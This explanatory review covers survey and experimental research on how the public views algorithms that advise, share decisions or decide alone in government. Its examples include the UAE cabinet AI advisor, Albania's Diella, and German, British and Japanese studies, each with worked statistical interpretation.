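# Should the algorithm advise, share the decision or decide alone? Public attitudes to algorithms in government

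## The three roles and how researchers study them

Governments use algorithms in areas such as immigration, tax and welfare. An algorithm here means any computer procedure that recommends or decides, from a short list of fixed rules to a system built on artificial intelligence (AI). Mark and Morison (2025), in *Governing AI Decision-Making*, give a British example of each. The Home Office applies fixed rules to immigration decisions, while the Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning (software that finds patterns in past data) to assess risk in welfare claims.

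Research on what the public thinks of AI has grown quickly. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 works published from 2011 to 2025, more than half of them from 2023 or 2024. Only 21 covered public administration. Some studies of attitudes to AI in government vary the algorithm's authority, so that it advises an official, shares the decision with one, or decides alone.

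### One school place under three arrangements

Suppose a school has 100 places and 160 applicants. The city's algorithm scores each application on distance from the school, siblings already there and special needs, and it ranks one girl 104th.

In an **advisory role**, the algorithm gives information or a recommendation, which a human is free to ignore. The admissions officer sees the girl's rank, reads her file and may offer her a place anyway, and no decision takes effect until the officer acts.

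In a **co-decision role**, the human and the algorithm share the authority to decide. The city might combine the algorithm's score with a panel's score, each counting for half. A panel that wants to admit the girl can give her a higher score, but it cannot simply overrule the algorithm. Or the city might require both to agree before it turns a child away, so either can block a rejection. Studies often use "hybrid" for any mixture of human and algorithm, so readers cannot tell from the word alone who can block which decisions.

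In a **sovereign role**, the algorithm decides alone, and no human approves or changes the decision before it takes effect. For example, the software ranks the children overnight and the rejection letters go out in the morning. The role is still sovereign even though officials chose the scoring rules, parents may appeal, and an officer may reverse the result weeks later, because nobody could step in between the calculation and the letter.

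The *final say* is the power to approve, change or reject a decision before it takes effect. This is narrower than having a "human in the loop", which only means that a person must take part. A clerk who has to press "send" on every letter is in the loop, but has no final say if the city forbids the clerk to alter a result.

### What the United Arab Emirates and Albania have done

The United Arab Emirates has given AI an advisory role at the top of government. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an "advisory member" of the cabinet and all federal boards from January 2026 (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*). In September 2026 the cabinet approved the rollout of a "Cabinet AI Advisor" (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet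 meeting*). Its 32 specialised assistants analyse policies and regulations, assess their impact and make recommendations (Aletihad, *AI adviser to work with ministers 24/7*, 2026). As described, the system cannot make decisions and ministers keep the final say, but this reading relies on the government's own announcements, which are weaker evidence than a legal text.

Albania promised something much closer to a sovereign role. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI avatar from the government's online services portal, as a minister who would oversee public procurement, the state's purchase of goods and works from companies. Rama told a party assembly that decisions on tenders would leave the ministries and be "passed into the hands of Diella", according to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*.

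Diella's legal role is far more modest. The Albanian Government's published cabinet list does not name Diella among the ministers and makes Rama responsible for its "establishment and functioning". When journalists asked President Bajram Begaj whether the arrangement violated the constitution, he stopped short of calling it a ministerial post, according to CP24's *Albania’s leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). Article 100 of the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). A month after the launch, DW saw no evidence that Diella had a real part in decisions.

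Procurement law does not fill the gap. Brojka (2026) writes in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* that the law's 2024 amendments let AI help draft requests for proposals, support electronic auctions, monitor contracts, and automate the freezing and unfreezing of a tender after a complaint, but not choose the winner. Brojka also expects the state to buy a different system for this work, and describes the Diella announcement as political communication. An undated notice from the Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives the autumn of the following year as the target for introducing AI into procurement.

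In November 2026, Rama was still speaking of Diella's control in the future tense. *Pas “Diellës”, krijohet “Gjoni”* (2026), a report on the news site Albeu.com, covers his announcement of a second AI, Gjoni, which is to join Diella in procurement. Rama added that anyone with a complaint would be able to check the process manually. The government has therefore announced a sovereign role for Diella, but there is no sign yet that the role is in force.

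A confirmed case of co-decision is harder to find. The complaints provision in Albanian law comes closest, because it permits software to freeze a tender by itself while officials choose the winner. The software and the officials would then each control part of the outcome, but there is no evidence of a working system that does this.

Sovereign machines do exist for simpler tasks. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that traffic lights long ago replaced police officers in directing traffic. Nobody approves each red light before drivers have to obey it. The many systems that handle benefits, visas and taxes fall between traffic lights and cabinet decisions, and their roles are often hard to establish from outside. Mark and Morison note that the Dutch public register lists only 5% of the AI systems that government bodies reported using, and that Britain's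 register is sparse. A citizen can learn that an agency uses an algorithm but still not know whether an official is allowed to overrule it.

### Three ways to measure the effect of the role

Most research on attitudes to AI describes those attitudes without testing what affects them. Nearly 60% of the works that Biały and colleagues reviewed used surveys, and 12.4% used survey experiments, in which researchers randomly vary what people read. Three designs are useful for comparing roles, and the examples below use invented numbers to show how each works.

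A *vignette experiment* gives people a short description of a situation and changes one or more details. The simplest way to isolate the algorithm's role is to show each person only one arrangement. For example, a researcher might split 900 parents at random into three groups of 300. All read about the same school, but one sentence differs: the algorithm advises the officer, shares the decision with a panel, or decides alone. Each parent then rates the fairness of the process from 1 to 7. The average ratings might be 5.0, 4.6 and 3.9, respectively.

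The estimated effect of moving from advice to sole decision is 3.9 − 5.0 = −1.1 points. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and trust in government, so differences in these traits could explain the gap only by chance. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% margin of error on a difference between two groups is 1.96 × √(1.5²/300 + 1.5²/300), or about 0.24 points. The 0.4-point difference between advice and co-decision is larger than that margin. A study this size could miss a 0.1-point difference, so a finding of "no difference" would not rule out a small one.

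The design cannot show how many people changed their view. An average fall of 1.1 points could mean that nearly everyone is slightly less content, or that a third of people are more than three points less content and the rest are just as content. Readers also guess at what the text leaves out. A parent who reads that a computer decides alone may assume that there is no appeal or that the city is trying to save money. The measured effect then includes those guesses, unless the researchers state the missing facts in every version.

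In the second design, researchers *survey the same person about several roles*. They can then count the people who accept an algorithm's advice but reject letting it decide alone, which they cannot do with the one-role vignette. The results are also more precise because each person serves as their own comparison. If 300 people rate all three arrangements and the correlation between their answers is 0.5, the margin of error in the example drops from 0.24 to about 0.17.

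When researchers ask the same people about each role, everyone can see the comparison. Someone who has just approved of an algorithm that advises may rate one that decides lower, because the contrast makes the absence of an official obvious or because they think the researcher expects a lower answer. Randomizing the question order helps with order effects but does not hide the contrast. A worse problem arises when the task changes along with the role. If a survey asks about AI that assists doctors and AI that replaces judges, nobody can tell whether a lower score for the second is due to the AI replacing people or to its use in courts.

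In a *conjoint experiment*, people choose between or rate options whose features vary at random. A parent might compare two admissions systems that differ in who decides, how often they make mistakes, how long they take and whether an appeal is possible, then compare several more pairs. Because the features vary independently, researchers can separate the effect of the role from the effect of accuracy or speed. The usual measure is the *average marginal component effect*, which is the change in the probability that people choose an option when one feature changes, averaged over the other features. If people pick advisory systems in 58% of their comparisons, co-decision systems in 52% and sovereign systems in 40%, the effect of moving from advice to sole decision is −18 percentage points.

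This is the best of the three designs for studying trade-offs, such as whether fewer mistakes make up for the loss of a human. It is poor at showing whether people find any of the options acceptable. A parent who dislikes both systems still has to pick one, so half the options are always chosen, however unpopular they are. A separate rating question solves this problem. The effect of the algorithm's role also depends on the systems' other features. For example, letting the algorithm decide alone may reduce support less when most of the systems allow an appeal. The average effect also may not reflect what most people prefer, because a minority who always choose by the role can outweigh a larger group with a mild preference the other way.

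All three usually record reactions to imagined cases. For example, a parent may rate software that assigns school places in a fictional city, where its decisions don't affect their own child.

### What the answers measure

Researchers ask about several kinds of approval and sometimes conflate them. Biały and colleagues distinguish an attitude, a favourable or unfavourable evaluation, from acceptance, which they define as willingness to use AI. They found that "trust" appears more than 100 times in the average paper, although only about a tenth of the papers focus on it. Definitions based on use fit government badly, because a family that wants a school place cannot choose a different admissions office. Here *acceptance* more often means willingness to live with a decision or arrangement, and *support* means wanting the government to adopt it. *Procedural fairness* is how fair people find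 the way a decision is made, whatever its result.

These may not go together in the same person. A father may oppose the new software and still accept his daughter's rejection as binding. He may also think the process treated her fairly but appeal anyway because he wants her to get the place.

Legitimacy has two senses, which Engel separates. One is prescriptive and concerns whether citizens have a duty to obey. The other is descriptive and concerns whether they regard the use of power as rightful. Surveys can only measure the second, so a high score does not make a system lawful or just. Political scientists divide the descriptive kind into three parts:

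| Type of legitimacy | What people judge | A question about the school |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Whether the decision is open to citizens' influence | Did parents have a say in the admissions rules? |
| Throughput | Whether a proper process produced it | Did the city handle every application correctly and openly? |
| Output | Whether it produces good results | Did the places go to the right children? |

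Throughput legitimacy and procedural fairness overlap, and a question written to measure one could often measure the other. Input and output are easier to distinguish. If the city adopts its scoring rules without consulting anyone, applies them identically to every child and cuts the average journey to school, a parent could reasonably give it a low score for input and high scores for throughput and output. If a citizens' assembly writes the rules but the software misreads the addresses, the parent may give a high score only for input.

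People may not keep the parts so separate in practice. Engel describes a laboratory experiment that involved no algorithm. Students earned money at a tedious task and owed 30% of it as tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. By default a random draw picked the recipient, but participants could pay for a system in which their votes counted. In one version the most popular organisation received all the money, in another the top three shared it, and in a third each organisation's share rose with its votes. The more influence a system gave participants, the more they were willing to pay for it and the more honestly they paid their tax.

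Engel concludes that participants wanted influence largely as a way to get the result they preferred, rather than for its own sake, since most expected, correctly, that the others would vote for recipients they themselves found acceptable. The same could happen when people judge algorithms. A parent who says that a sovereign system leaves citizens without a voice may mainly fear that it will turn down the wrong children. Researchers can separate the two concerns only if they also fix the results people expect, or ask about them.

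## Experiments on political decisions: the EU budget and wind power sites

In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, Starke and Lünich (2020) gave Germans one of three descriptions of how the EU sets its annual budget, which differed in who made the decision. Everyone saw the same pie chart of where the money goes and answered separate questions about voice, process and outcome.

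The respondents came from the SoSci Open Access Panel, whose members answer surveys without pay. Starke and Lünich invited 3,000 of them between 8 and 22 April 2019, and 612 finished the questionnaire. Removing people who failed an attention check or rushed through left 572, each of whom had read one randomly chosen text of about 250 words. Every version gave the size of the budget (€160 billion in 2018, about 1% of the EU's economic output) and its purposes, such as transport links and environmental protection. The versions differed in how the budget came about:

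| Version | Who drafts the budget | What happens to the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians alone (182 people) | The European Commission prepares it and submits it to national governments and the "democratically elected European Parliament" | EU institutions debate it, negotiate and, "if necessary", adapt it until all of them accept it |
| Hybrid (186 people) | Computers at the European Court of Auditors, the EU's financial watchdog, gather all data available at EU level, and an "artificial intelligence" calculates the optimal split within a few hours | EU institutions debate it, negotiate and, "if necessary", adapt it until all of them accept it |
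| AI alone (204 people) | The same computers make the same calculation | The Court of Auditors audits the result and presents it to the Commission's president and budget commissioner "for signature" |

"Hybrid" here means that the AI advises, since the institutions can still change its draft. They have the final say with or without the AI, so moving from politicians to hybrid changes only who writes the draft. Moving from hybrid to AI alone removes the debate and the power to amend.

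The AI-alone condition does not quite give AI a sovereign role, because auditors check the budget and two commissioners sign it, though the text leaves open whether any of them could refuse. Readers noticed these people, rating the part played by politicians and political institutions at 2.63 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.41 for the hybrid and 4.45 for politicians alone. A budget that no human had to sign might have scored worse than this one.

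### What each step costs

All four outcomes used scales from 1 (do not agree) to 5 (agree). For input, respondents judged whether all citizens could take part and whether "people like me" could voice opinions and influence the process. For throughput, they judged whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate. Starke and Lünich split output legitimacy into whether the process could achieve four goals, including a more competitive European economy, and whether respondents accepted the decision, agreed with it and felt satisfied by it.

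| Outcome | Average: politicians alone | Average: hybrid | Average: AI alone | First step: politicians to hybrid | Second step: hybrid to AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input legitimacy | 1.90 | 1.66 | 1.45 | −0.262 (p = 0.011) | −0.232 (p = 0.009) |
| Throughput legitimacy | 2.92 | 2.84 | 2.55 | −0.070 (p = 0.481) | −0.276 (p = 0.004) |
| Expected goal attainment | 3.37 | 3.31 | 3.18 | −0.083 (p = 0.383) | −0.140 (p = 0.151) |
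| Agreement with the decision | 3.15 | 3.12 | 2.67 | +0.025 (p = 0.809) | −0.372 (p < 0.001) |

The steps come from a statistical model that allows for noise in individual questions and missing answers, so they do not exactly match the gaps between the raw averages. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the role made no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

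The article's text contains some errors that are clear from its own figures. It gives the second step for goal attainment as −0.014, but the model's means of 3.29 and 3.15 imply −0.14. It gives the first step for agreement as −0.25, but the results table has +0.025. The text also reports support for the hypothesis that politicians would beat the hybrid on throughput and rejects the hypothesis that the hybrid would beat AI alone, but the p-values show the reverse.

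Input legitimacy, or how much voice respondents felt they had, fell by about a quarter of a point when a machine wrote the first draft, and by about the same amount again when the institutions no longer made the decision. Some of the first fall may come from the wording, because only the politicians' version mentions that voters elect the Parliament. Respondents felt they had very little voice even when politicians acted alone, with an average rating of 1.90, close to the bottom of the scale.

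Having a machine draft the budget made no detectable difference to how fair and appropriate people found the process (throughput) or how willing they were to accept the result (agreement), provided that politicians debated the draft afterwards. Both ratings fell clearly when the machine decided alone.

The first step may still cause some loss. The 95% confidence interval for throughput, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −0.26 to +0.12, so a loss almost as large as the one at the second step could have gone undetected. The two steps also don't necessarily differ just because one is statistically significant and the other is not. On a rough calculation from the published figures, the second step is larger than the first by 0.40 points for agreement, with a margin of error of about 0.36, and by 0.21 points for throughput, with a margin of about 0.33. The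 evidence that the fall is concentrated at the second step is therefore reasonably good for agreement but only suggestive for throughput.

Expected goal attainment declined slightly at both steps. Neither decline was significant by itself, but the total decline from politicians to AI alone was (−0.22, p = 0.014). Starke and Lünich had instead expected people to credit an algorithm with better results than politicians, and an algorithm under democratic supervision with the best results.

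These falls are relative to politicians, and summaries sometimes overstate them. AI alone averaged 3.18 for achieving the EU's goals, slightly above the midpoint, and the scales have no cutoff below which a decision counts as illegitimate. Biały and colleagues nevertheless write that people consistently saw fully autonomous AI decisions as illegitimate. People rated AI alone the least legitimate of the three arrangements, but they also rated politicians alone poorly on input.

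### Why the same pie chart matters

The pie chart never changed, so the split of the money cannot explain why agreement fell. People were less willing to accept an identical budget when they believed an AI had set it. This partly separates dislike of the procedure from fear of its results, which Engel's tax experiment showed are easily confused.

The separation is incomplete, though, because respondents also expected AI alone to achieve less, and some may have rejected the decision for that reason. The chart showed the actual 2018 budget, while the questionnaire stressed that the AI versions described only a potential process. A respondent who ticked "I accept the decision" could therefore have meant the budget in the chart or a future one that an AI might produce. Starke and Lünich also didn't say what the AI was trying to optimise, so respondents had to decide for themselves whether "optimal"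 meant, for example, the most growth, the least pollution or the fairest division between countries.

Few people have strong feelings about how the EU divides its budget. Lünich and Kieslich tested a more divisive allocation in Germany in March and April 2021, when COVID-19 vaccines were still scarce. Their 1,602 respondents read that either the country's standing vaccination commission or an algorithm had given early doses to teachers or to prisoners. Respondents strongly favoured the teachers. Dislike of the group given priority reduced the decision's perceived legitimacy to the same extent whether the commission or the algorithm had decided. The experiment had no hybrid version, so it cannot show whether legitimacy falls when an algorithm begins to share the decision or when it decides alone. But it does suggest that using an algorithm does little to protect the legitimacy of an unpopular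 decision.

### How far the budget result can be trusted

The second step, from the hybrid to AI alone, is the cleaner comparison because both texts describe a hypothetical procedure in which the same computers make the same calculation. The politicians' text describes how the EU really works. People who simply prefer a familiar procedure would therefore rate the hybrid lower, so the first step, from politicians to the hybrid, includes that preference as well as any reaction to the AI.

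The second step gives the algorithm more authority, but it also removes the Parliament and the national governments, leaving only auditors and two commissioners. A budget that commissioners wrote and signed without consulting Parliament might also have lost support, even with no algorithm involved. Starke and Lünich did not include such a version, so they cannot tell how much of the fall is due to objections to AI and how much to objections to bypassing elected institutions. They suggest that people accept the hybrid because politicians can modify or overrule the system, but they did not test this explanation.

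About 59% of the sample had a tertiary education, and political interest averaged 3.85 out of 5. Random assignment does not make such a sample representative of Germany. Starke and Lünich think their panel probably viewed existing EU institutions slightly more favourably than the general population does, which would exaggerate how far ratings fell below those for politicians. They also suspect that the panel knew more about digital technology, though it is unclear in which direction that would affect the results. Germans were also more open than the average European to algorithms in politics, so the same experiment elsewhere might have found a larger fall.

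Starke and Lünich preregistered the study, meaning that they published their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. An appendix to the preprint, *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020), lists what they changed. They had planned to measure throughput with six words but dropped "just", "reliable" and "trustworthy" because the other three fitted their statistical model better. The throughput result therefore applies to a narrower idea of good process than the one they set out to measure, and it leaves out reliability, on which a machine might have done comparatively well.

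The remaining weakness is that the scenario was hypothetical. In 2019 nobody was close to letting an AI allocate the EU's budget, and respondents had no experience of anything like it. Their answers were first reactions to a short text about an institution that many of them found remote. A decision about where to put wind turbines is much less remote.

### Choosing sites for wind turbines

German law requires the country to set aside 2% of its land for wind power by 2032, up from about 0.5% in 2023. Residents and environmental groups often sue over the choice of sites. *With AI through the energy crisis?* (Lünich, Roth and Starke, 2026) tested whether help from AI changes how legitimate people find these choices. Its scenario was based on WindGISKI, a German pilot project that uses AI to identify suitable sites.

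The article appeared in 2026, but the fieldwork ran from 22 July to 3 August 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. The 1,205 respondents came from a commercial panel, with quotas that matched the German population on age, gender and education. About a third of them were at each of three education levels, so they are a much better cross-section of the country than the budget study's volunteers.

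In the hybrid version, an AI proposes sites based on technical and geographical data, as well as data on local acceptance and the make-up of the population. In the human version, a citizens' council selects the areas. In both versions, the regional authority has to approve the selection. The experiment therefore repeats the first step of the budget study, in which the AI takes over the proposal and humans still decide.

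The table compares the two first steps. A minus sign means the hybrid scored lower. The intervals for the budget study are calculated from its p-values.

| Outcome | EU budget, 2019: politicians to hybrid (95% interval) | Wind sites, 2022: citizens' council to hybrid (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Input legitimacy | −0.26 (−0.46 to −0.06) | −0.23 (−0.34 to −0.12) |
| Throughput legitimacy | −0.07 (−0.26 to +0.12) | −0.01 (−0.11 to +0.09) |
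| Expected goal attainment | −0.08 (−0.27 to +0.10) | +0.01 (−0.08 to +0.10) |
| Agreement with the decision | +0.03 (−0.18 to +0.23) | −0.06 (−0.17 to +0.05) |

When the AI made proposals subject to human approval, perceived voice fell by about a quarter of a point in both studies, and no other measure changed detectably. In the wind study, the drop had a standardised coefficient of 0.12, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is conventionally considered small. That study's larger sample also makes the absence of other detectable effects more informative. In the budget study, throughput fell by 0.28 points and agreement by 0.37 when the AI decided alone. Losses of that size lie well outside the wind study's intervals, so AI proposals with human approval almost certainly did not reduce either measure that much there.

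The fall in input has another obvious explanation, which Lünich and colleagues acknowledge. The human version let citizens deliberate in a council, while the hybrid only included them in a dataset. People may have missed the council and cared little about the AI. German planners do not routinely convene such councils, so the human version was more participatory than normal practice. A comparison with an ordinary planning office might have produced a smaller gap. The same reasoning makes it notable that the AI matched a citizens' council on fairness and appropriateness.

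The effects may also be missing because respondents did not see the two versions as very different. When asked how large a part technical applications played, they gave the hybrid about 3.6 out of 5 and the citizens' council about 3.2. On a similar question about automation, respondents in the budget experiment gave the hybrid 4.16 and politicians alone 2.11. Many respondents in the wind experiment apparently assumed that modern planning uses plenty of technology whoever proposes the sites. A text that described the AI's part more vividly might have provoked a stronger reaction.

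With other factors held constant, a one-point more favourable attitude to wind power went with 0.88 points more agreement with the decision, while whether the council or AI drew up the list made no detectable difference. Trust in AI was more closely tied to throughput and agreement when people judged the hybrid than when they judged the council, so the similar averages partly conceal a division between people who trust AI and people who do not. Lünich and colleagues did not assign these attitudes at random, so the figures are associations and do not prove cause.

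### Does a crisis make AI more acceptable?

Half the respondents in each group also read a passage that presented energy as a matter of national security. Russia had invaded Ukraine five months earlier, and the passage quoted Robert Habeck, then Germany's economics minister, calling energy a weapon in an economic conflict. Political scientists call this *securitisation*, which means presenting an issue as an existential threat that justifies extraordinary measures.

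Lünich and colleagues made no prediction about the effect of a sense of emergency, because they thought it could work in either direction. It might make people care more about speed and less about participation, which would favour the AI. Or the higher stakes might make people want an identifiable person to hold responsible, which would favour the humans.

The security passage had no detectable effect on any of the four outcomes or on the gap between the council and the hybrid. For input legitimacy, the gap was 0.22 points without the passage, and the estimated change with it was 0.02 points (95% interval −0.20 to +0.25). The data are therefore compatible with a security framing that almost closes the gap and with one that roughly doubles it, so they provide little evidence about whether emergencies change people's attitudes.

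People already knew about the energy crisis from the news, so the experiment also compared those who had just been reminded of it with those who had not, rather than with people unaware of it. People who had not read the passage still rated the part that national security played in the decision at about 2.8 out of 5, compared with about 3.4 among those who had. In the summer of 2022, with gas supplies from Russia in doubt, perhaps hardly anyone in Germany thought of energy as an ordinary planning matter.

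### The step that the wind study leaves out

Lünich and colleagues did not test a version in which the AI chose the sites alone, so their experiment cannot show whether the authority's approval kept the hybrid's ratings level with the council's. Respondents might have objected strongly to an AI that designated land without approval, as the budget readers did, or many might have let the AI decide because turbine sites seemed technical enough.

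The evidence is therefore stronger for the first step than for the second. Two German experiments on the first step had consistent results, despite covering different topics and using different kinds of sample. For these political decisions, the only experiment on the second step is the 2019 budget study, with its educated volunteers and signing commissioners. Surveys that ask directly about AI replacing politicians are also relevant, but they have no randomly assigned hybrid for comparison.

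The lack of a version in which the AI decides alone also weakens the test of securitisation, a theory about measures that bypass normal democratic rules. An AI that makes suggestions to a planning authority bypasses very few of those rules. An AI that could designate the land next to someone's house for wind power, with no official able to stop it, would be a much better test of what people will accept in an emergency.

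## Surveys that ask the same people about assistance and replacement

Each respondent in the EU budget experiment judged a single procedure, but other researchers have asked the same people about several roles for AI in politics. Their surveys mostly measure support for using AI rather than acceptance of the decisions it helps to make, and they tend not to include politicians working without AI as an option.

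### Six jobs for AI in German government

König (2022), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence*, surveyed 1,115 people in Germany aged 18 to 74 in August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. Participants came from a commercial online panel, with quotas for age, gender and region. König excluded people who failed an attention check, said their answers should not be used, or finished in under five minutes, which left 925.

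Respondents first read a short text about AI, with examples of systems that assist or replace professionals outside politics. König asked them to keep in mind that the technology would probably improve, and then to rate six uses of AI from 1 to 5.

| Use of AI | Group |
|---|---|
| Routine administrative tasks | Administration |
| Complex administrative tasks | Administration |
| Informing political decisions, for example in ministries | Assisting politicians |
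| Helping members of parliament with their decisions | Assisting politicians |
| Taking decisions that politicians would otherwise take | Replacing politicians |
| Standing for election | Replacing politicians |

Only routine administration had an average score above the midpoint of 3. Support was lower for uses that gave AI more authority, and very low for both ways of replacing politicians. Informing ministries and helping members of parliament also scored below the midpoint, even though politicians could ignore the AI in both cases.

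Both the role and the task change down the list, with the tasks moving from office work to politics. The fairest comparison is between helping members of parliament and taking politicians' decisions for them, because both uses concern political decisions. König didn't ask about a co-decision role, such as an AI whose agreement a ministry would need. The wording also leaves open whether anyone could stop an AI that takes politicians' decisions, so it doesn't quite describe a sovereign role.

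An AI that won an election might be expected to be more acceptable than one that simply took over, because it would at least have the voters' consent. But some respondents may just have found the election question silly, since the German wording has robots running for offices such as mayor, an idea König took from a 2018 election in Tokyo.

### Do people who accept replacement also accept assistance?

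König sorted the six uses into the three pairs in the table using a principal component analysis, which finds sets of questions whose answers rise and fall together. For example, people who liked the idea of AI in routine administration also tended to like it in complex administration.

A *Mokken scale* tests whether the uses form a ladder, so that people who accept a stronger role also accept the weaker ones. Suppose that, out of 1,000 people, 600 accept an AI that helps parliament and 100 accept one that takes politicians' decisions. If the two answers were unrelated, 40% of those 100 people would reject the help while accepting the takeover. That makes 40 people whose answers break the ladder. If the survey finds only 10 such people, the scale's coefficient is:

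H = 1 − 10/40 = 0.75

The coefficient H is 1 if nobody's answers violate the expected order, and 0 if violations are as common as they would be by chance. Researchers conventionally call a scale strong if H is at least 0.5. For five-point ratings, they count violations at every step of the rating scale instead of treating each answer as a yes or no. König's six questions formed a strong scale, so few people wanted AI to govern but not to advise.

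A strong scale can exist alongside a very large gap in support between the two roles, because it doesn't measure how far up the ladder people are willing to go. In the example, 90 people accept both roles and 510 accept assistance but not replacement.

### Views of democracy and support for replacement

König also asked people how democracy should work, and compared five views:

- **Liberal:** politicians should debate openly and compromise, and citizens should be able to contest what they decide.
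- **Technocratic:** experts should find the best policies.
- **Populist:** politics should carry out the one true will of the people.
- **Majoritarian-relativist:** politics should follow whatever the majority currently feels.
- **Post-democratic:** citizens should leave professional politicians to get on with governing.

These views did not help to predict support for AI in administration or as an assistant to politicians once König controlled for people's general opinion of AI, but they did help to predict support for replacing politicians. People who endorsed the liberal view more strongly were less willing to let AI replace politicians, and this was the strongest link among the five views. Populists were also less willing, while people with majoritarian-relativist or post-democratic views were more willing.

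People who wanted experts to govern were no more supportive than others of replacing politicians with AI, although one of the three technocracy questions, used alone, did show a weak positive link. König suggests that these people have human experts in mind.

General optimism about AI was by far the best predictor of support for AI in administration and as an assistant. Its link with support for replacement was less than half as strong. König's models explained 41% of the variation in support for administrative uses and 35% for assistance, but only 16% for replacement. Part of the drop may be because most people rated replacement very low, which left little variation to explain. But liking AI also seems to make people comfortable with an AI assistant in a ministry without making them want an AI in charge.

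Unhappiness with politics explained very little of people's openness to replacement. People less satisfied with how democracy works were slightly more open to it, but political disaffection, a measure of how badly people think politicians represent them, had no clear link with it. König measured these attitudes all at one time, so the survey cannot show that one causes another.

About 10% of respondents averaged 3 or higher on the two replacement questions. Someone who gave 3 to an AI that takes politicians' decisions but 1 to a robot mayor would average 2 and not be counted in that group. The share who would at least tolerate AI decisions may therefore be somewhat above 10%.

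### Britain and Japan after ChatGPT

Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, put questions similar to König's to members of YouGov's online panel in the UK and Rakuten Insight's in Japan in November 2024. They excluded people who skipped a question or answered "don't know", which left 990 of 1,322 Britons and 2,117 of 2,611 Japanese. The results leave out a quarter of the British sample and almost a fifth of the Japanese one, including many of the undecided.

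Respondents thought about how AI might advance over the next few years and rated two uses of it in politics from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely"). One use was advisory, "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions". The other was "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians".

The wording favours assistance. It presents better decisions as a benefit of AI that helps, but not of AI that takes over. It also mentions robots only in the question about replacement, which may bring science fiction to mind. These differences, rather than the AI's role itself, could explain some of the gap between the answers.

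Average support fell from 2.12 for assistance to 1.40 for replacement in the UK, and from 2.48 to 2.21 in Japan. Both uses scored below 3 in both countries, so even assistance was unpopular.

Almost half of the Britons gave assistance the lowest possible rating, and nearly four in five gave that rating to replacement. Slightly more than half rated assistance 2 or higher, but only slightly more than a fifth rated replacement that high. Roughly three in ten Britons, at least, must therefore have given some support to assistance and none to replacement.

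The low British score for assistance can be compatible with the budget experiment, where an AI draft had no detectable effect on agreement with the decision. People can oppose bringing AI into parliament and still accept a law that an AI helped to prepare. The surveys also took place in different countries, five years apart.

### How large are the two falls?

A fall of 0.72 points is hard to judge without knowing how much people differ from one another. A *standardised difference* deals with this by dividing the average fall by the standard deviation of the individual falls. Pickering and colleagues do not report that standard deviation, but it can be worked out from the standard deviations of the two answers (s₁ and s₂) and the correlation between them (r):

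standard deviation of the falls = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂)

They give a single correlation of 0.5, without separate figures for the two countries. Assuming that it holds in each, the UK calculation is:

√(1.21² + 0.86² − 2 × 0.5 × 1.21 × 0.86) = √1.163 ≈ 1.08

0.72 ÷ 1.08 ≈ 0.67

| | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Support for assistance: mean (standard deviation) | 2.12 (1.21) | 2.48 (1.11) |
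| Support for replacement: mean (standard deviation) | 1.40 (0.86) | 2.21 (1.11) |
| Average fall | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Standard deviation of the falls, if r = 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| Standardised difference | 0.67 | 0.24 |

By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The British fall is between medium and large, and the Japanese one is small. Neither is likely to be a chance result, since the 95% margins of error on the raw falls are only about 0.07 points in the UK and 0.05 in Japan.

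The assumed correlation affects the exact figures but not the contrast between the countries. For correlations from 0.3 to 0.7, the standardised difference would be 0.57 to 0.83 in the UK and 0.21 to 0.31 in Japan.

The British result may understate the fall in ratings from assistance to replacement because of a *floor effect*, which occurs when many people are already at the bottom of a scale. Britons who gave assistance a 1 could not rate replacement any lower, however much more they disliked it. The whole average fall therefore comes from the other half of the sample, whose ratings must have dropped by at least 1.3 points on average.

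But the floor also makes the British standardised difference look larger, because it bunches the answers on replacement together and lowers their standard deviation to 0.86. One way to avoid this is to divide the fall by the standard deviation of the answers on assistance alone. The British figure is then 0.60, and the Japanese one is still 0.24.

The difference between the countries may be partly due to how people use rating scales. Japanese answers were less spread out than British ones on all seven other attitude scales in the survey, including trust in government and willingness to take risks. If Japanese respondents avoid the ends of a scale, they will look more tolerant of a robot government than Britons who hold the same view but tick "do not support at all".

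### Who supports which role

In both countries, people supported assistance and replacement more if they thought AI was beneficial, knew how it could help them and were less afraid of it. As in Germany, a good opinion of AI was more strongly linked to support for assistance than for replacement. In the UK, people who rated AI one point more beneficial on a seven-point scale gave assistance 0.23 points more support, but replacement only 0.08 points more. The Japanese figures were 0.18 and 0.07.

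Younger people were more open to replacement in both countries, and in Japan they were also more open to assistance. Women were more sceptical of both roles than men were. In the UK, much of that difference disappeared when Pickering and colleagues controlled for attitudes to AI, which suggests that British women were more wary of AI in general, not especially of its use in politics.

Britons who trusted the government were more willing to let AI assist parliament, but no more willing to let it take over. This may be because people who trust politicians are willing to give them a new tool but see no reason to replace them. In Japan, people who trusted the government were more supportive of AI in both roles.

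Right-leaning Britons were slightly more supportive of both roles, contrary to what Pickering and colleagues expected. In their discussion, they describe the Japanese left as more supportive than the right, but their models show no significant link between ideology and support in Japan.

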